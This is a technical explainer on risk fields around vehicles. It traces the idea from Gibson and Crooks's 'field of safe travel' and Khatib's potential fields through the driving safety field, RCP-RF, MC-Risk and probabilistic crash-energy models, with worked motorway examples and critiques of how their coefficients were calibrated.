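# Risk fields for moving vehicles and their use in learned traffic-prediction models

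## What a risk field is and where the idea came from

A risk field is a function that gives a danger value to each point of the road plane at a given moment. The values are high around other vehicles and low in empty lanes. Engineers use risk fields to plan paths for automated cars, to assist drivers, and as inputs to neural networks that predict where vehicles will go or how dangerous a scene feels to a driver. Papers also call a risk field a safety field or a potential field.

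### From a single number to a surface

A car is travelling along a two-lane motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). It is the ego vehicle, the vehicle from whose point of view a model computes risk. A second car is 50 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at 25 m/s. A third car, travelling at 27 m/s, is 12 metres ahead in the neighbouring lane and about to cut in.

The usual warning measure for such a scene is time-to-collision (TTC), the seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and course. Within one lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. For the slower car that gives 50/5, or 10 seconds, which is comfortable. For the third car TTC is infinite, because on their present courses the two vehicles never touch. Once that car has crossed the line, with the gap still near 12 metres and a closing speed of 3 m/s, TTC is 4 seconds. The lowest TTC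 in the scene has fallen from 10 seconds to 4 within one lane change, which an attentive driver would have anticipated. If the third car instead does 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero and its TTC stays infinite even after the cut-in, although the ego vehicle is now only 0.4 seconds of travel behind it.

TTC is still useful. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*, cite 1976 work by Lee showing that TTC predicts how people brake as they approach an obstacle. TTC takes little computation, as Tan, Wang and Zhong (2023) acknowledge in *RCP-RF*, but they argue that time-based measures suit only fixed kinds of scenario and can overstate risk, which makes an automated car too cautious. A TTC value also has no location, so it can't show a driver whether the safer place is to the left, to the right or further back.

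A field supplies the location. Take a toy version in which each vehicle carries a smooth hump of danger:

$$R(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta x^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{\Delta y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

Here Δx is the distance from the vehicle's centre along the road and Δy is the distance across it. The two widths σ set how far the risk extends, for example 20 metres lengthwise and 1.5 metres sideways. With these widths, lanes 3.5 metres wide, and 17 metres along the road between the centres of the two cars, the third car contributes 0.05 at the ego vehicle's position while it stays in its own lane, 0.35 when it is halfway across the line, and 0.70 once it is in front. The value rises smoothly during the same manoeuvre that made TTC jump.

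The contours of the field are lines that join points of equal risk. Around a vehicle in this example, they are long, narrow ellipses. The gradient, (∂R/∂x, ∂R/∂y), points in the direction in which risk rises fastest, so moving the opposite way lowers it fastest. A planner can also add up the values along candidate paths and choose the path with the smallest total.

Two cautions about the toy formula also apply to many of the real ones. It ignores speed, so a car approaching the ego vehicle counts the same as one pulling away, and most published formulas are designed to fix faults of this kind. Its values also have no unit, so a value of 0.70 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of a crash, and the formula provides no way to convert it into a probability.

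Much of the subject depends on the distinction between collision risk and perceived risk. Collision risk is the chance of a crash, sometimes multiplied by its severity, whatever the driver feels. Perceived risk is the danger that a driver or passenger feels, and researchers measure it by ratings, comments or the moments when people take over from an automated system. The two often rise together, but a passenger may feel tense beside a lorry that is holding its lane and feel no danger 12 metres behind a car at motorway speed, so a risk field that fits one kind of risk well may fit the other badly.

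### The field of safe travel

The earliest precursor of the risk field comes from psychology and contains no formula for danger. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, proposed that a driver steers within a "field of safe travel", which they defined as the "field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded". This field stretches ahead of the car like a tongue, shaped by obstacles, road edges and the car's limited ability to turn at speed. Unlike a modern risk field, it marks where the car can go, with danger being whatever bounds that area.

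Gibson and Crooks described the field as part of the driver's experience, but they also held that it exists objectively, "whether or not the driver is aware of it". In their view, driving skill lies largely in how well the perceived field matches the real possibilities for movement. Their distinction between the perceived and the objective field is an early form of the modern one between perceived risk and collision risk.

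Their account contains one quantity, the field-zone ratio. This is the depth of the field, meaning the open distance ahead, divided by the minimum stopping zone, meaning the distance the car needs to stop. Driving begins to feel dangerous when the stopping zone grows until it nearly fills the field. In a footnote, Gibson and Crooks drew an awkward consequence for road safety, which is that better brakes alone do not make driving safer. Suppose a driver keeps 90 metres open with a stopping distance of 45 metres, a ratio of two. Better brakes cut the stopping distance to 30 metres. The driver soon learns this and, because the ratio stays constant, accepts a field of 60 metres, which leaves the same relative margin as before.

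A model could compute little of the original 1938 account. Shavit (2026), in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*, a study of the geometry of parking, points out that the "lines of clearance" drawn around obstacles in 1938 represent degrees of attraction and repulsion without specifying distances, and that the field-zone ratio is a braking margin that gives no information about clearance along a path. Kolekar and colleagues describe the original study as qualitative, based on discussions between a psychologist and a student of driving, with little empirical validation since. Johnson, Engström and Victor, of the automated-driving company Waymo, likewise write in *The Field of Safe Motion* that the idea stayed conceptual for almost 90 years. Their version checks at each moment whether the driver still has a collision-free escape route, given what the car can physically do and what other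 road users might foreseeably do. This yes-or-no test of paths is closer to the 1938 drawing than most risk fields are.

The idea shaped how researchers think about margins. Bärgman and colleagues (2015), who studied drivers turning left across oncoming traffic, take from it the view that people keep distances from other road users to feel safe and comfortable, and that these distances vary with circumstances. The idea did not explain what makes a driver act when a margin shrinks.

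In *A model for the role of motivational factors in drivers' decision making* (1974), the Finnish psychologists Näätänen and Summala described driving as a conflict between the desire to do something, such as overtake, and the subjective risk of doing it. Their book *Road user behaviour and traffic accidents* developed this into a closed loop of motives, felt risk and expectations about the traffic situation. Later modellers define perceived risk as the driver's subjective probability of an event multiplied by the event's consequence, and assume that the driver makes a correction only when that product exceeds a personal threshold.

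This theory differs from its rivals in having a threshold. In Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, drivers keep the risk they feel at a target level; in Fuller's related theory, they keep the difficulty of the driving task at a target level. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, argue that a model which holds risk at a set level will always track some reference line, such as the centre of the road. Real drivers wander within the lane and correct only near its limits, which researchers call satisficing, and a threshold allows for this behaviour. If the theory is right, the most important contour on a map of perceived risk is the one at the threshold, because drivers don't respond to differences in risk below it.

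Perceived risk may not control how people drive. According to a report by TERNZ, a New Zealand transport research organisation, risk ratings correlate with drivers' safety margins, but some researchers think perceived risk results from the driving experience and plays no part in controlling it. The report also describes drivers who keep inadequate margins even when they perceive high risk. A field that reproduces risk ratings may therefore not predict what the driver does next.

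### Potential fields for robots, and then for cars

The mathematics of most risk fields comes from a different source, Khatib's *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (1986). Planning software of the time could find collision-free paths for robot arms, but it generally ran several orders of magnitude slower than the robot could respond. Khatib moved obstacle avoidance into the fast control loop by treating the workspace as a landscape of artificial energy. The goal attracts the robot's hand, obstacles repel it, and the motors apply the force that corresponds to the downhill slope.

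The repulsive part has a simple form. If ρ is the shortest distance to the obstacle, ρ₀ the distance at which its influence ends and η a constant that sets the strength, then

$$U(\rho)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-\frac{1}{\rho_0}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } \rho\le\rho_0,\qquad U(\rho)=0 \quad \text{for } \rho>\rho_0.$$

The energy rises without limit toward the obstacle's surface, which makes the surface a barrier, and falls smoothly to zero at ρ₀, so objects farther away than that exert no force on the robot. Khatib based ρ₀ on the robot's speed and its ability to decelerate. Gibson and Crooks had based the stopping zone on much the same considerations, though ρ₀ does not depend on anyone's perception.

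Two other properties of potential fields carried over to the traffic models. Potentials add, so the field for a scene with many obstacles is the sum of their separate terms. The field can also change over time, so it can represent moving obstacles. Khatib demonstrated the method on a PUMA 560 industrial arm that avoided moving objects seen by a camera.

Khatib identified the method's main weakness in the same paper. In a cluttered space, the sum of attractions and repulsions can form a local minimum, a hollow away from the goal where a robot that only follows the slope will get stuck. A car following such a field could stop behind a parked lorry, where the pull of its destination balances the lorry's push, even if the lane beside it is empty. Khatib proposed leaving global strategy to a slower planner and using the field for local avoidance.

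Potential fields suited roads because roads contain few kinds of object and have a known shape. Tan and colleagues credit Sattel with bringing potential fields to automotive path planning. The method also reached cars through driver assistance, where the engineers Gerdes, Rossetter and Saur worked on a "hazard map" whose slope produces control forces on the car. They examined what happens when the hazards move. They treated vehicle following as a safety distance combined with a hazard function, and found that familiar rules, such as keeping a constant time gap to the car in front, fit this scheme unchanged.

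Engineers and psychologists judge a risk field by different standards. An engineer who wants a car to avoid obstacles can shape the field in any way that produces a smooth path without collisions. A psychologist's field has to match what people feel or do, including their mistakes. Kolekar and colleagues remark that nobody had tested whether the potential-field planners drove like humans, which is not a flaw in the planners, since they were built for another purpose.

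Later models combine the two ideas. The driving safety field, an influential Chinese model, adds up contributions from vehicles, road conditions and driver behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as navigation through "subjective risk fields" in which each obstacle emits a repulsive potential. The phrase comes from psychology and the repulsive potential from Khatib. Modellers who call a repulsive term subjective still have to compare it with real drivers to find out whether it measures their fear.

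### Three places to put the danger

The formulas differ more in what they assign the danger to than in their exponentials and constants. The motorway cut-in illustrates the options.

Most models assign risk to the area around each of the other road users. Another car, for example, has a hump of risk that moves with it and may be stretched forwards in proportion to its speed. The ego vehicle's risk is the height of the combined surface at its own position. These humps are easy to draw and add up, but a hump that depends only on the other car is the same whether the ego vehicle is closing in on that car or falling back.

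A model can instead compute danger by projecting both cars forward at their present velocities and finding their closest approach, which is the smallest future distance between them and the time at which it occurs. At 30 and 27 m/s, with the cars still in their own lanes, the ego vehicle draws level after about 5.7 seconds, with 3.5 metres between the centres. Closest approach therefore gives two usable numbers in a scene where TTC gave no value. Both numbers assume that neither driver turns the wheel, but one of them is about to do so.

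The remaining option places the field ahead of the ego vehicle to represent where its driver believes the car may soon be, as in Kolekar and colleagues' Driver's Risk Field. Other road users are assigned costs, and risk accumulates where a costly object lies inside the field. This arrangement is the closest to Gibson and Crooks's. Because the field extends only forwards, it misses a lorry closing in from behind.

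### Predicting motion, and measuring the error

All three constructions use present positions and velocities, but drivers care about the next few seconds. Trajectory prediction forecasts the positions of a vehicle, called the target vehicle, over that period from its recent motion. A typical highway model takes three seconds of past positions for the target and its neighbours and predicts the following five seconds. The neighbours matter because road users interact. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes interaction as occurring when road users' behaviour reflects the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time soon. For example, the third car's decision to cut in depends on the gap, which the ego driver can close.

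The models that do this are mostly sequence models, which are neural networks for ordered data. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the positions one time step at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each step, learned "gates" with values between zero and one set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the memory to output. By the last observed step, the memory summarizes the motion so far, and the network uses it to forecast the motion that follows.

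Attention uses all the items in its input at once instead of processing them step by step. The network turns each item, such as a neighbouring vehicle or a past moment, into a key and a value, both lists of numbers. It turns whatever it is gathering information for into a query. It then compares the query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A Transformer is a network built from many such operations. In cross-attention, the queries come from one set of data and the keys and values from another. An obvious way to add a risk field is to take the queries from the target's past motion and the keys and values from the risk values around it.

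Prediction studies score their forecasts by distance from the path that the vehicle really took. Rahmani and colleagues give the standard definitions. With $\hat{y}_t$ for the predicted position, $y_t$ for the true one and T for the number of future steps, the average and final displacement errors are

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat{y}_T-y_T\rVert .$$

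Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the distances before averaging them and then takes the root, so large errors count for more. If a forecast is off by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.6 metres at three successive moments, its ADE is 0.8 metres, its FDE is 1.6 metres and its RMSE is 0.99 metres. Many models predict several possible paths, and minADE and minFDE count only the best one. A model that predicts more paths is more likely to include a good one, so a minADE over ten paths is not comparable with one over five. All of these measures treat a one-metre error along the lane the same as a one-metre error across it, although an error across the lane may put the car in somebody else's way.

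To learn what a risk field contributes to such a score, researchers use an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component, retrain the model and compare the results. The design of the comparison matters more than usual here, because a network that already receives every road user's position and speed can in principle compute the field itself. Any gain must therefore come from the convenient form in which the field presents that information, or from the extra parameters added with it. Replacing the field with plain distances while keeping the network the same size is more informative than deleting the field and its branch of the network, which changes both at once.

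Much of the evidence rests on a few collections of driving data. NGSIM, from a programme of the US Federal Highway Administration, contains vehicle paths that software extracted from video of two California motorways, US 101 and I-80, in 2005. Its positions are noisy, and its traffic is often congested. The highD dataset, which a group in Aachen published in 2018, comes from drones above German motorways near Cologne and follows about 110,000 vehicles at six sites with much smaller position errors. Both consist almost entirely of ordinary driving without crashes, so researchers can use them to test whether a field improves position forecasts, but hardly to test whether its peaks mark real danger. SHRP2, a large American naturalistic study, fills part of that gap. Its organisers fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers, recorded their everyday driving between 2010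 and 2013, and had analysts label the crashes and near-crashes. None of the three includes a moment-by-moment rating of how much danger the drivers felt.

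## Fields spread around other vehicles and the road

The driving safety field is the best-known model that represents danger as a field around other road users. Wang Jianqiang's group at Tsinghua University introduced the concept in 2014 and 2015. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016) then gave it concrete formulas and tested it on the road in *Driving safety field theory modeling and its application in pre-collision warning system*. Tan and colleagues call it the foundation of many later models.

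### Three fields and their sources

The driving safety field is the sum of a potential field, a kinetic field and a behaviour field. The potential field comes from things that do not move. At a distance r from a stationary object, such as a parked car, its strength is

$$E_R=\frac{K\,R\,M}{r^{k_1}}$$

The constant K sets the scale, and k₁ sets how fast the strength falls with distance. R stands for the condition of the road at the object. It is the product of four functions, one each for visibility, tyre grip, curvature and slope, so the effects of fog, ice and a bend on the risk multiply.

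M is the object's virtual mass, which represents how much harm a collision with it would do:

$$M=m\,T\,\left(1.566\times10^{-14}\,v^{6.687}+0.3345\right)$$

Here m is the real mass in kilograms, T is a factor for the type of object (higher for a pedestrian than for an animal) and v is the speed in km/h. Wang and colleagues obtained the bracket by fitting a curve to Chinese accident statistics for 2013. Deaths per accident ranged from 0.314 on the slowest class of road, with an average speed of 30 km/h, to 0.672 on the fastest, at 100 km/h. The fitted curve is almost flat and then very steep. A car at 50 km/h has a virtual mass only 1 per cent above that of a parked car, while at 100 km/h the figure has doubled. The basis for this is thin, since the curve has three fitted constants and only five data points, and the five classes of road differ in much besides speed. (The plot of the same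 fit has the exponent 6.667, which matches the 100 km/h figure better.)

Moving objects create the kinetic field, which has the same form with one more factor:

$$E_V=\frac{K\,R\,M}{r^{k_1}}\cdot\frac{k_3}{k_3-v\cos\theta}$$

The angle θ lies between the car's direction of travel and the line from the car to the point. Wang and colleagues borrowed the factor from the Doppler effect, which makes a siren sound higher ahead of an ambulance than behind it. The constant k₃ corresponds to the wave's speed, and they set it to 45. This value makes sense only in metres per second, because their test cars exceeded 45 km/h. For a car at 27 m/s, the factor is 2.5 straight ahead, 1 to the side and 0.63 behind. With k₁ = 1.2, a contour that passes 10 metres to the side of this car extends 21 metres ahead of it and 7 metres behind. At half the speed, the same contour extends 13 metres ahead and 8 metres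 behind.

The field stretches ahead of a moving car because the car will soon occupy that space. A car travelling at 27 m/s reaches a point 20 metres ahead in less than a second, while it moves away from a point 20 metres behind. A field that differs by direction is called anisotropic.

The behaviour field represents the other drivers. It equals the kinetic field of a driver's car multiplied by a risk factor between 0 and 1, which is a weighted sum of scores for the driver's physical and mental state, cognition, skill and record of traffic violations. This is added to the kinetic field, so a driver with a factor of 0.5 raises the car's total to one and a half times its kinetic field. A warning system would rarely have any of these scores for other drivers.

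Lane lines belong to the potential field, but they behave like springs. With D for the lane width and r for the distance from the line, the strength is

$$E_L=L_T\,R\left(\frac{D}{2}-r\right)^{k_2}$$

The field around a lane line is zero in the middle of the lane and greatest on the line. The factor L_T depends on traffic law. Wang and colleagues use 3 for a solid line and 2 for a dashed one in their illustrations.

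### A calculation with two cars

The motorway scene from the previous section shows how the parts combine. A slower car is ahead at 25 m/s, and another is about to cut in at 27 m/s. If every car is 5 metres long, their centres are 55 and 17 metres from the ego vehicle's centre, measured along the road. The example uses illustrative coefficients, with K = 0.5, k₁ = 1.2 and k₃ = 45 as in the published sketches of the field. It also sets R = T = 1, gives each car a mass of 1,400 kg and omits the behaviour field.

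| | Slower car ahead | Car in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between centres | 55 m | 17.4 m |
| Virtual mass | 725 kg | 897 kg |
| Direction factor at the ego vehicle | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Field strength at the ego vehicle | 1.9 | 9.2 |
| Lane weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted strength | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The lane weight reduces the influence of a car in another lane. It equals (D/2d) raised to a power k₄, here 1, and is capped at 1, where d is the distance of the other car's centre from the middle of the ego vehicle's lane. The weighted strengths initially add up to 6.5. When the second car is halfway across the line, its weight reaches 1 and the total rises to 11.2, then hardly changes. Almost all of the rise comes from the lane weight, because the distance between the two cars stays nearly the same throughout the manoeuvre.

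None of these numbers depends on the ego vehicle's speed, which enters only in the steps that follow. Wang and colleagues multiply the field strength by the ego vehicle's own virtual mass to get a force. They integrate this force over distance, starting infinitely far away, to get a "safety potential energy", and they multiply it by the closing speed to get the rate at which that energy grows. They apply the lane weights to both quantities, add up the contributions of all sources, and combine the two totals into a driving safety index:

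$$DSI=\alpha\cdot SPE+(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{d(SPE)}{dt}$$

In the road test, α was 0.06. If the car that cuts in matches the ego vehicle's speed of 30 m/s, its rate term and the closing speed used in TTC are both zero, but its energy term still reflects how close it is.

### What adding assumes

Forces are vectors, so opposite forces cancel. A car just ahead and another just behind would push the ego vehicle in opposite directions and leave a net force near zero, even though the driver is boxed in. This cancellation causes the local minima in Khatib's method. It would also make a risk measure miss the danger, so Wang and colleagues add energies, which have no direction. For the same reason, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) add the magnitudes of the field vectors in *A Driving Risk Surrogate and Its Application in Car-Following Scenario at Expressway*.

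Adding up risks in this way assumes that enough small risks equal one large one. Two scenes with the ego vehicle at 100 km/h test this assumption. In the dangerous scene, one other car is 15 metres ahead in the same lane at 50 km/h, so a collision is about 1.1 seconds away. In the harmless scene, four other cars drive at 100 km/h. Two are in the ego vehicle's lane and two in the next lane, and in each lane one car's centre is 60 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and the other's is 60 metres behind. With the coefficients used above, the dangerous car produces a field strength of 5.0 at the ego vehicle, while the four harmless cars together produce 17.6. More than half of that 17.6 comes from the car following in the same lane, because the ego vehicle is in the stretched part of that car's field.

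The harmless scene still scores more than three times as high as the dangerous one on the full index with α = 0.06, even though the index includes closing speed, which is zero in the harmless scene. This happens because the energy decays slowly with distance. When k₁ is 1.2, the energy at 60 metres is still 80 per cent of its value at 20 metres. If k₁, which nobody has measured, is 2 instead, the order reverses and the dangerous scene scores more than twice as high.

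The rate term also brings back some of the cancellation that the energies were meant to avoid, because a car moving away contributes a negative rate. If a car 60 metres behind the ego vehicle in the dangerous scene drops back at 80 km/h, it lowers the summed rate by about a third, even though the car in front is as close to a collision as before. A system can avoid this by keeping each road user's contribution alongside the total or by using the largest contribution.

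### Faults in the source terms, and RCP-RF

Wu and colleagues replace virtual mass with powers of the vehicle's length and width, because roadside cameras and radars cannot weigh vehicles and drivers judge other vehicles by their size. They also object that virtual mass raises the risk behind a fast car as well as in front of it, whereas drivers feel less threatened by the rear of a car that is moving faster. The formulas partly support this second objection. For equal mass and distance, the field behind a car falls from 0.33 at a standstill to 0.26 at 70 km/h because of the Doppler factor, then rises to 0.44 at 100 km/h because the increase in virtual mass outweighs that factor.

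Tan and colleagues set out to make the field depend on the ego vehicle's motion as well. Their RCP-RF model is a weighted sum of a road term, a car term and a pedestrian term. The car term is roughly the inverse of a "virtual distance", in which the other car's length is multiplied by a factor k before the model divides the real distance by it. If the two cars are approaching each other with a relative speed Δv, k is 1 + log₂(1 + Δv). If they are separating, it is

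$$k=\left(1+e^{-\Delta v/v_{ego}}\right)\frac{\text{width}}{\text{length}}$$

An approaching car with a relative speed of 7 m/s gets k = 4. For a separating car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, k is at most 0.8. At the same distance, the same car's field is therefore at least five times as strong when it is approaching.

Tan and colleagues model road edges as an exponential wall and painted lines as a smooth ridge. The ridge is higher for a double amber line, which separates opposing traffic, than for a dashed white one. The pedestrian term combines time to collision (TTC) with an estimate of how often near-accidents occur at a given speed and distance.

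The RCP-RF tests used NGSIM recordings from the US 101 motorway and a drive with two cars in Hefei. In both, the RCP-RF curves changed visibly as the other car sped up or cut in, while those of an earlier model barely moved. This shows that the field responds to relative motion, but the tests included no outcome, such as braking or a near-crash, to check the size of the response against. The curves show what share of the map has a risk above each value, so they measure how far a car's field extends, not the risk at the ego vehicle's position. The algorithm also divides each vehicle's field by its own maximum, so a motorcycle and a lorry have equal peaks.

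### A field for weaving segments

A weaving segment is a stretch of expressway where an on-ramp is soon followed by an off-ramp, so vehicles joining, leaving and driving through have to cross each other's paths. In *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a field for weaving segments with one term for obstacles, one for lane lines and road edges, and one for the ramps.

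Their obstacle term measures nearness in seconds. A distance of x metres along the other car's direction of travel and y metres across it, counted from the edges of the car's body, becomes

$$T^*=\frac{\sqrt{y^2+\mu^2x^2}}{\mu v},\qquad \mu=0.01476+\frac{0.8}{v}$$

At 15 m/s, μ is 0.068, so one metre sideways counts as much as 14.7 metres lengthwise. A point 30 metres ahead of the car and a point 2 metres beside it are therefore both about 2 seconds away. At 25 m/s, one metre sideways counts as much as 21 metres lengthwise, so the field is narrower. To get the field's strength, the model divides the car's mass by this time, T* (the full version takes the shortest such distance over the car's predicted path), and multiplies the result by an exponential that depends on direction, speed and acceleration. With the fitted coefficients, the exponential makes the field of a car at a steady 15 m/s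 about 3.2 times as strong ahead as behind at equal T*. The field is a long wedge that shifts further forward when the car accelerates and back when it brakes. The driving safety field cannot shift in this way. A slow reaction time or weak brakes strengthen the whole field.

The road term has separate coefficients for road edges, solid lines and dashed lines. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the fitted values give a strength of 9.6 at a road edge, 5.0 on a solid line and 2.05 on a dashed one. Ma and colleagues treat any strength above 4 as impassable, so their planner can change lanes over a dashed line but not over a solid one.

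The ramp term applies only in a mandatory lane-change zone, and only to vehicles that need to change lanes there. For a driver leaving the expressway, the term rises ever faster in the inner lanes towards the start of the off-ramp and is zero in the outermost lane. It partly represents the danger of missing an exit, so two cars at the same spot can have different risk values if only one of them needs to leave.

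Ma and colleagues fitted the coefficients to drone video of two weaving segments and checked them on two others. They picked 30 situations with a TTC below 3 seconds as high-risk, 100 as low-risk, and 200 in which a driver had just changed lanes, braked hard or accelerated hard. They assumed that drivers act to bring their risk back into an acceptable band, and searched for coefficients that placed the 200 situations inside it. The upper limit of the band, 4, is the lowest field value among the high-risk situations, so it depends on a single situation selected by TTC, the measure the field is meant to improve on. The lower limit, 1.2, is as far below the low-risk average as the upper limit is above it.

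The band describes how people drive there and is a poor guide to safety. Behind a car travelling at a steady 15 m/s, the risk falls below the ceiling at about 6 metres, or 0.4 seconds of travel. A follower more than 18 metres behind, or 1.2 seconds, counts as overly cautious. In a check on nearly 8,000 groups of vehicles, each lasting three seconds and built around a car joining or leaving the expressway, the risk exceeded the ceiling in 14.9 per cent, too many for the ceiling to plausibly mark imminent danger. That share changed little when Ma and colleagues altered three of the coefficients by 10 per cent.

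They then ran a planner that uses the field on 30 recorded cases. Planning took 67 to 91 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of scene. In the four cases they show in detail, the planner completed its lane changes in 31 per cent less time than the human drivers and 20 per cent less than a planner trained by reinforcement learning. To assess safety, they compared the field values along the paths in two of these cases. In the harder one, only their planner stayed below 4, but 4 was a fixed limit for that planner and not for the others. The result therefore confirms that the planner obeys its limit but leaves open whether its paths are safer.

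### Separate terms for different road users

Link, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MC-Risk*, add a field for motor vehicles, a field for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and a penalty for the road. The vehicle field lies along the paths that a neural network predicts for each vehicle and includes a version of virtual mass, averaged over the predicted path. Pedestrians get a simpler formula because they are harder to predict:

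$$E_{ped}=\frac{H}{\left(\dfrac{d_\parallel}{\gamma+k_1|v_\parallel|}\right)^2+\left(\dfrac{d_\perp}{\delta+k_2|v_\perp|}\right)^2+1}$$

The distances d∥ and d⊥ run along and across the pedestrian's heading, and v∥ and v⊥ are the components of the velocity in those directions. H sets the height of the field, and the other constants set its extent. The field is centred ahead of the pedestrian, at a distance proportional to walking speed. The road penalty is largest off the road, smaller in oncoming lanes and smallest in neighbouring lanes in the same direction. It applies even when those lanes are empty.

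The test of MC-Risk is more demanding than most because it compares the field with other methods on a public benchmark, RiskBench. The benchmark consists of simulated traffic scenes with labels for the road user that poses the risk, and Link and colleagues used the scenes that end in a collision. They classed a road user as risky if the highest field value at its position exceeded a threshold. MC-Risk's F1 score, which balances missed risks against false alarms, was 68.6 per cent, compared with 65.7 for a rule that flags everything within a fixed distance and 59.0 for the best of the methods that predict paths and check them for overlap. Its lead over the distance rule was larger in the last second before the greatest danger, when it scored 90.8 per cent against 82.0. The distance rule did better on a measure of consistent tracking, with 77.1 per cent against 74.0.

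A lead of three points over a fixed distance is modest, and the set-up favoured MC-Risk. Link and colleagues tried every threshold for MC-Risk on the test scenes and kept the best, but ran the rival methods at their default settings. Since every scene ends in a crash, the scores also don't measure how often the field would raise an alarm in ordinary traffic.

The ablations better isolate the effect of each term. Replacing the pedestrian formula with the vehicle formula lowered F1 from 68.6 to 61.4 per cent, the largest drop. Removing the widening of the vehicle field with speed lowered it to 65.1 per cent. Removing the road penalty did not change F1 and affected only a timing measure that penalises late errors, which worsened from 14.8 to 19.7. The road penalty may still help a planner stay in its lane, but it did not help identify which road user was dangerous.

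### Coefficients, thresholds and comparisons between papers

Most coefficients in these models are set by hand. Wang and colleagues say they did not calibrate theirs. In their road test, every driver had a risk factor of 0.5, every road factor was 1, and k₁ was 1, a value that makes their energy formula divide by zero. A decade later, *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) also defines a field as a weighted sum with free coefficients, with terms for obstacles, lanes, road edges and comfort. Liu advises setting the coefficients from traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics. Another option is a learned field, in which a network fits the scores to data.

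The warning thresholds are not firmly grounded either. Wang and colleagues' index had no fixed range, so they divided it by its value in a standard dangerous scene, in which a car follows an identical one at a headway of 1 second and a TTC of 4 seconds. They then set the two warning levels at the 50th and 90th percentiles of the values recorded in their test. Half of those values therefore lie above the first level and a tenth above the second, however safe or dangerous the driving was.

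The test involved 24 drivers on a straight road in Beijing, with another car that cut in about 100 times and pretended to 199 times. The relative index averaged 0.575 in the second before the drivers braked and 0.268 in the second after. The inverse of TTC fell too, but it was negative in 5.5 per cent of the readings before braking, which would mean the car ahead was pulling away and there was no danger. When no other car was cutting in, that share was 0.4 per cent. Drivers were evidently braking for the car in the next lane, which the field includes but TTC does not. Wang and colleagues did not report how often the index was just as high when nobody braked, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

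Wu and colleagues argue that a threshold found for one kind of scene fails in another, and that a system can't recognise every kind of scene in time to switch thresholds. They convert the field into an acceleration by dividing the force by the size of the ego vehicle, and fitted the coefficients to 3,063 pairs of leading and following cars in Nanjing. An acceleration has a unit and can be compared with what a driver did. But it measures how strongly drivers respond, so a model fitted to drivers who habitually follow too closely would assign little risk to close following.

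| Model | Scale of the result | Origin of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ratio to a standard dangerous scene | By hand, except for the speed term in virtual mass |
| Wu and colleagues | Acceleration in m/s² | Fitted to car-following in Nanjing |
| Tan and colleagues | Peak of each car's field set to 1 | Mostly free weights |
| Ma and colleagues | Acceptable band from 1.2 to 4 | Fitted to drone video, with TTC labels |
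| Link and colleagues | Threshold with the best F1 score | Tunable constants |

A risk of 4 in one of these models therefore can't be compared directly with a risk of 4 in another. Even within one model, increasing K tenfold multiplies the field strength of every vehicle by ten without changing which car ranks as the most dangerous. To compare the models fairly, researchers have to use the same scenes and test how well each field ranks or predicts an outcome from outside the models, such as a crash, a braking response or a driver's rating.

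## Fields computed from a possible future collision

In *Probabilistic field approach for motorway driving risk assessment*, Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020) objected that the driving safety field is not based on factors that correlate with crash statistics. They proposed the probabilistic driving risk field (PDRF), which multiplies the probability of a collision at the ego vehicle's predicted future location by the energy that the ego vehicle would absorb in the crash. The resulting risk is measured in joules.

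### Collision probability times crash energy

For another vehicle, the risk is

$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\,m_e\,\beta^2\,|\mathbf{V}|^2\cdot p,\qquad \beta=\frac{m_o}{m_e+m_o}$$

Here m_e and m_o are the masses of the ego vehicle and the other vehicle, **V** is their relative velocity and p is the probability that they collide. Everything before p is the crash energy, assuming the two vehicles stay locked together after impact. The factor β gives the lighter vehicle the larger share. A car that collides with a lorry ten times as heavy absorbs ten times as much energy as the lorry, and 3.3 times as much as it would if it hit an identical car at the same relative speed.

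To compute the probability, the model assumes that the ego vehicle keeps its present velocity. It draws the other vehicle's accelerations along and across the road from separate normal distributions, usually centred on zero, and holds both constant until a chosen moment τ seconds ahead. The model rules out reversing, headings more than about 10 degrees off the direction of the road, and accelerations that the vehicle cannot produce. The standard deviation of each distribution is called the acceleration noise, and it can be estimated from sensor data on the vehicle's recent driving.

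If both vehicles were points, the other one would reach the ego vehicle's position at time τ only with the accelerations

$$a_x=-\frac{2(\Delta x+\Delta v_x\tau)}{\tau^2},\qquad a_y=-\frac{2(\Delta y+\Delta v_y\tau)}{\tau^2}$$

where Δx and Δy give its position relative to the ego vehicle, along and across the road, and Δv_x and Δv_y give its relative velocity. Real vehicles are rectangles, so a range of accelerations makes them overlap. The model adds up the probability over that range to get p.

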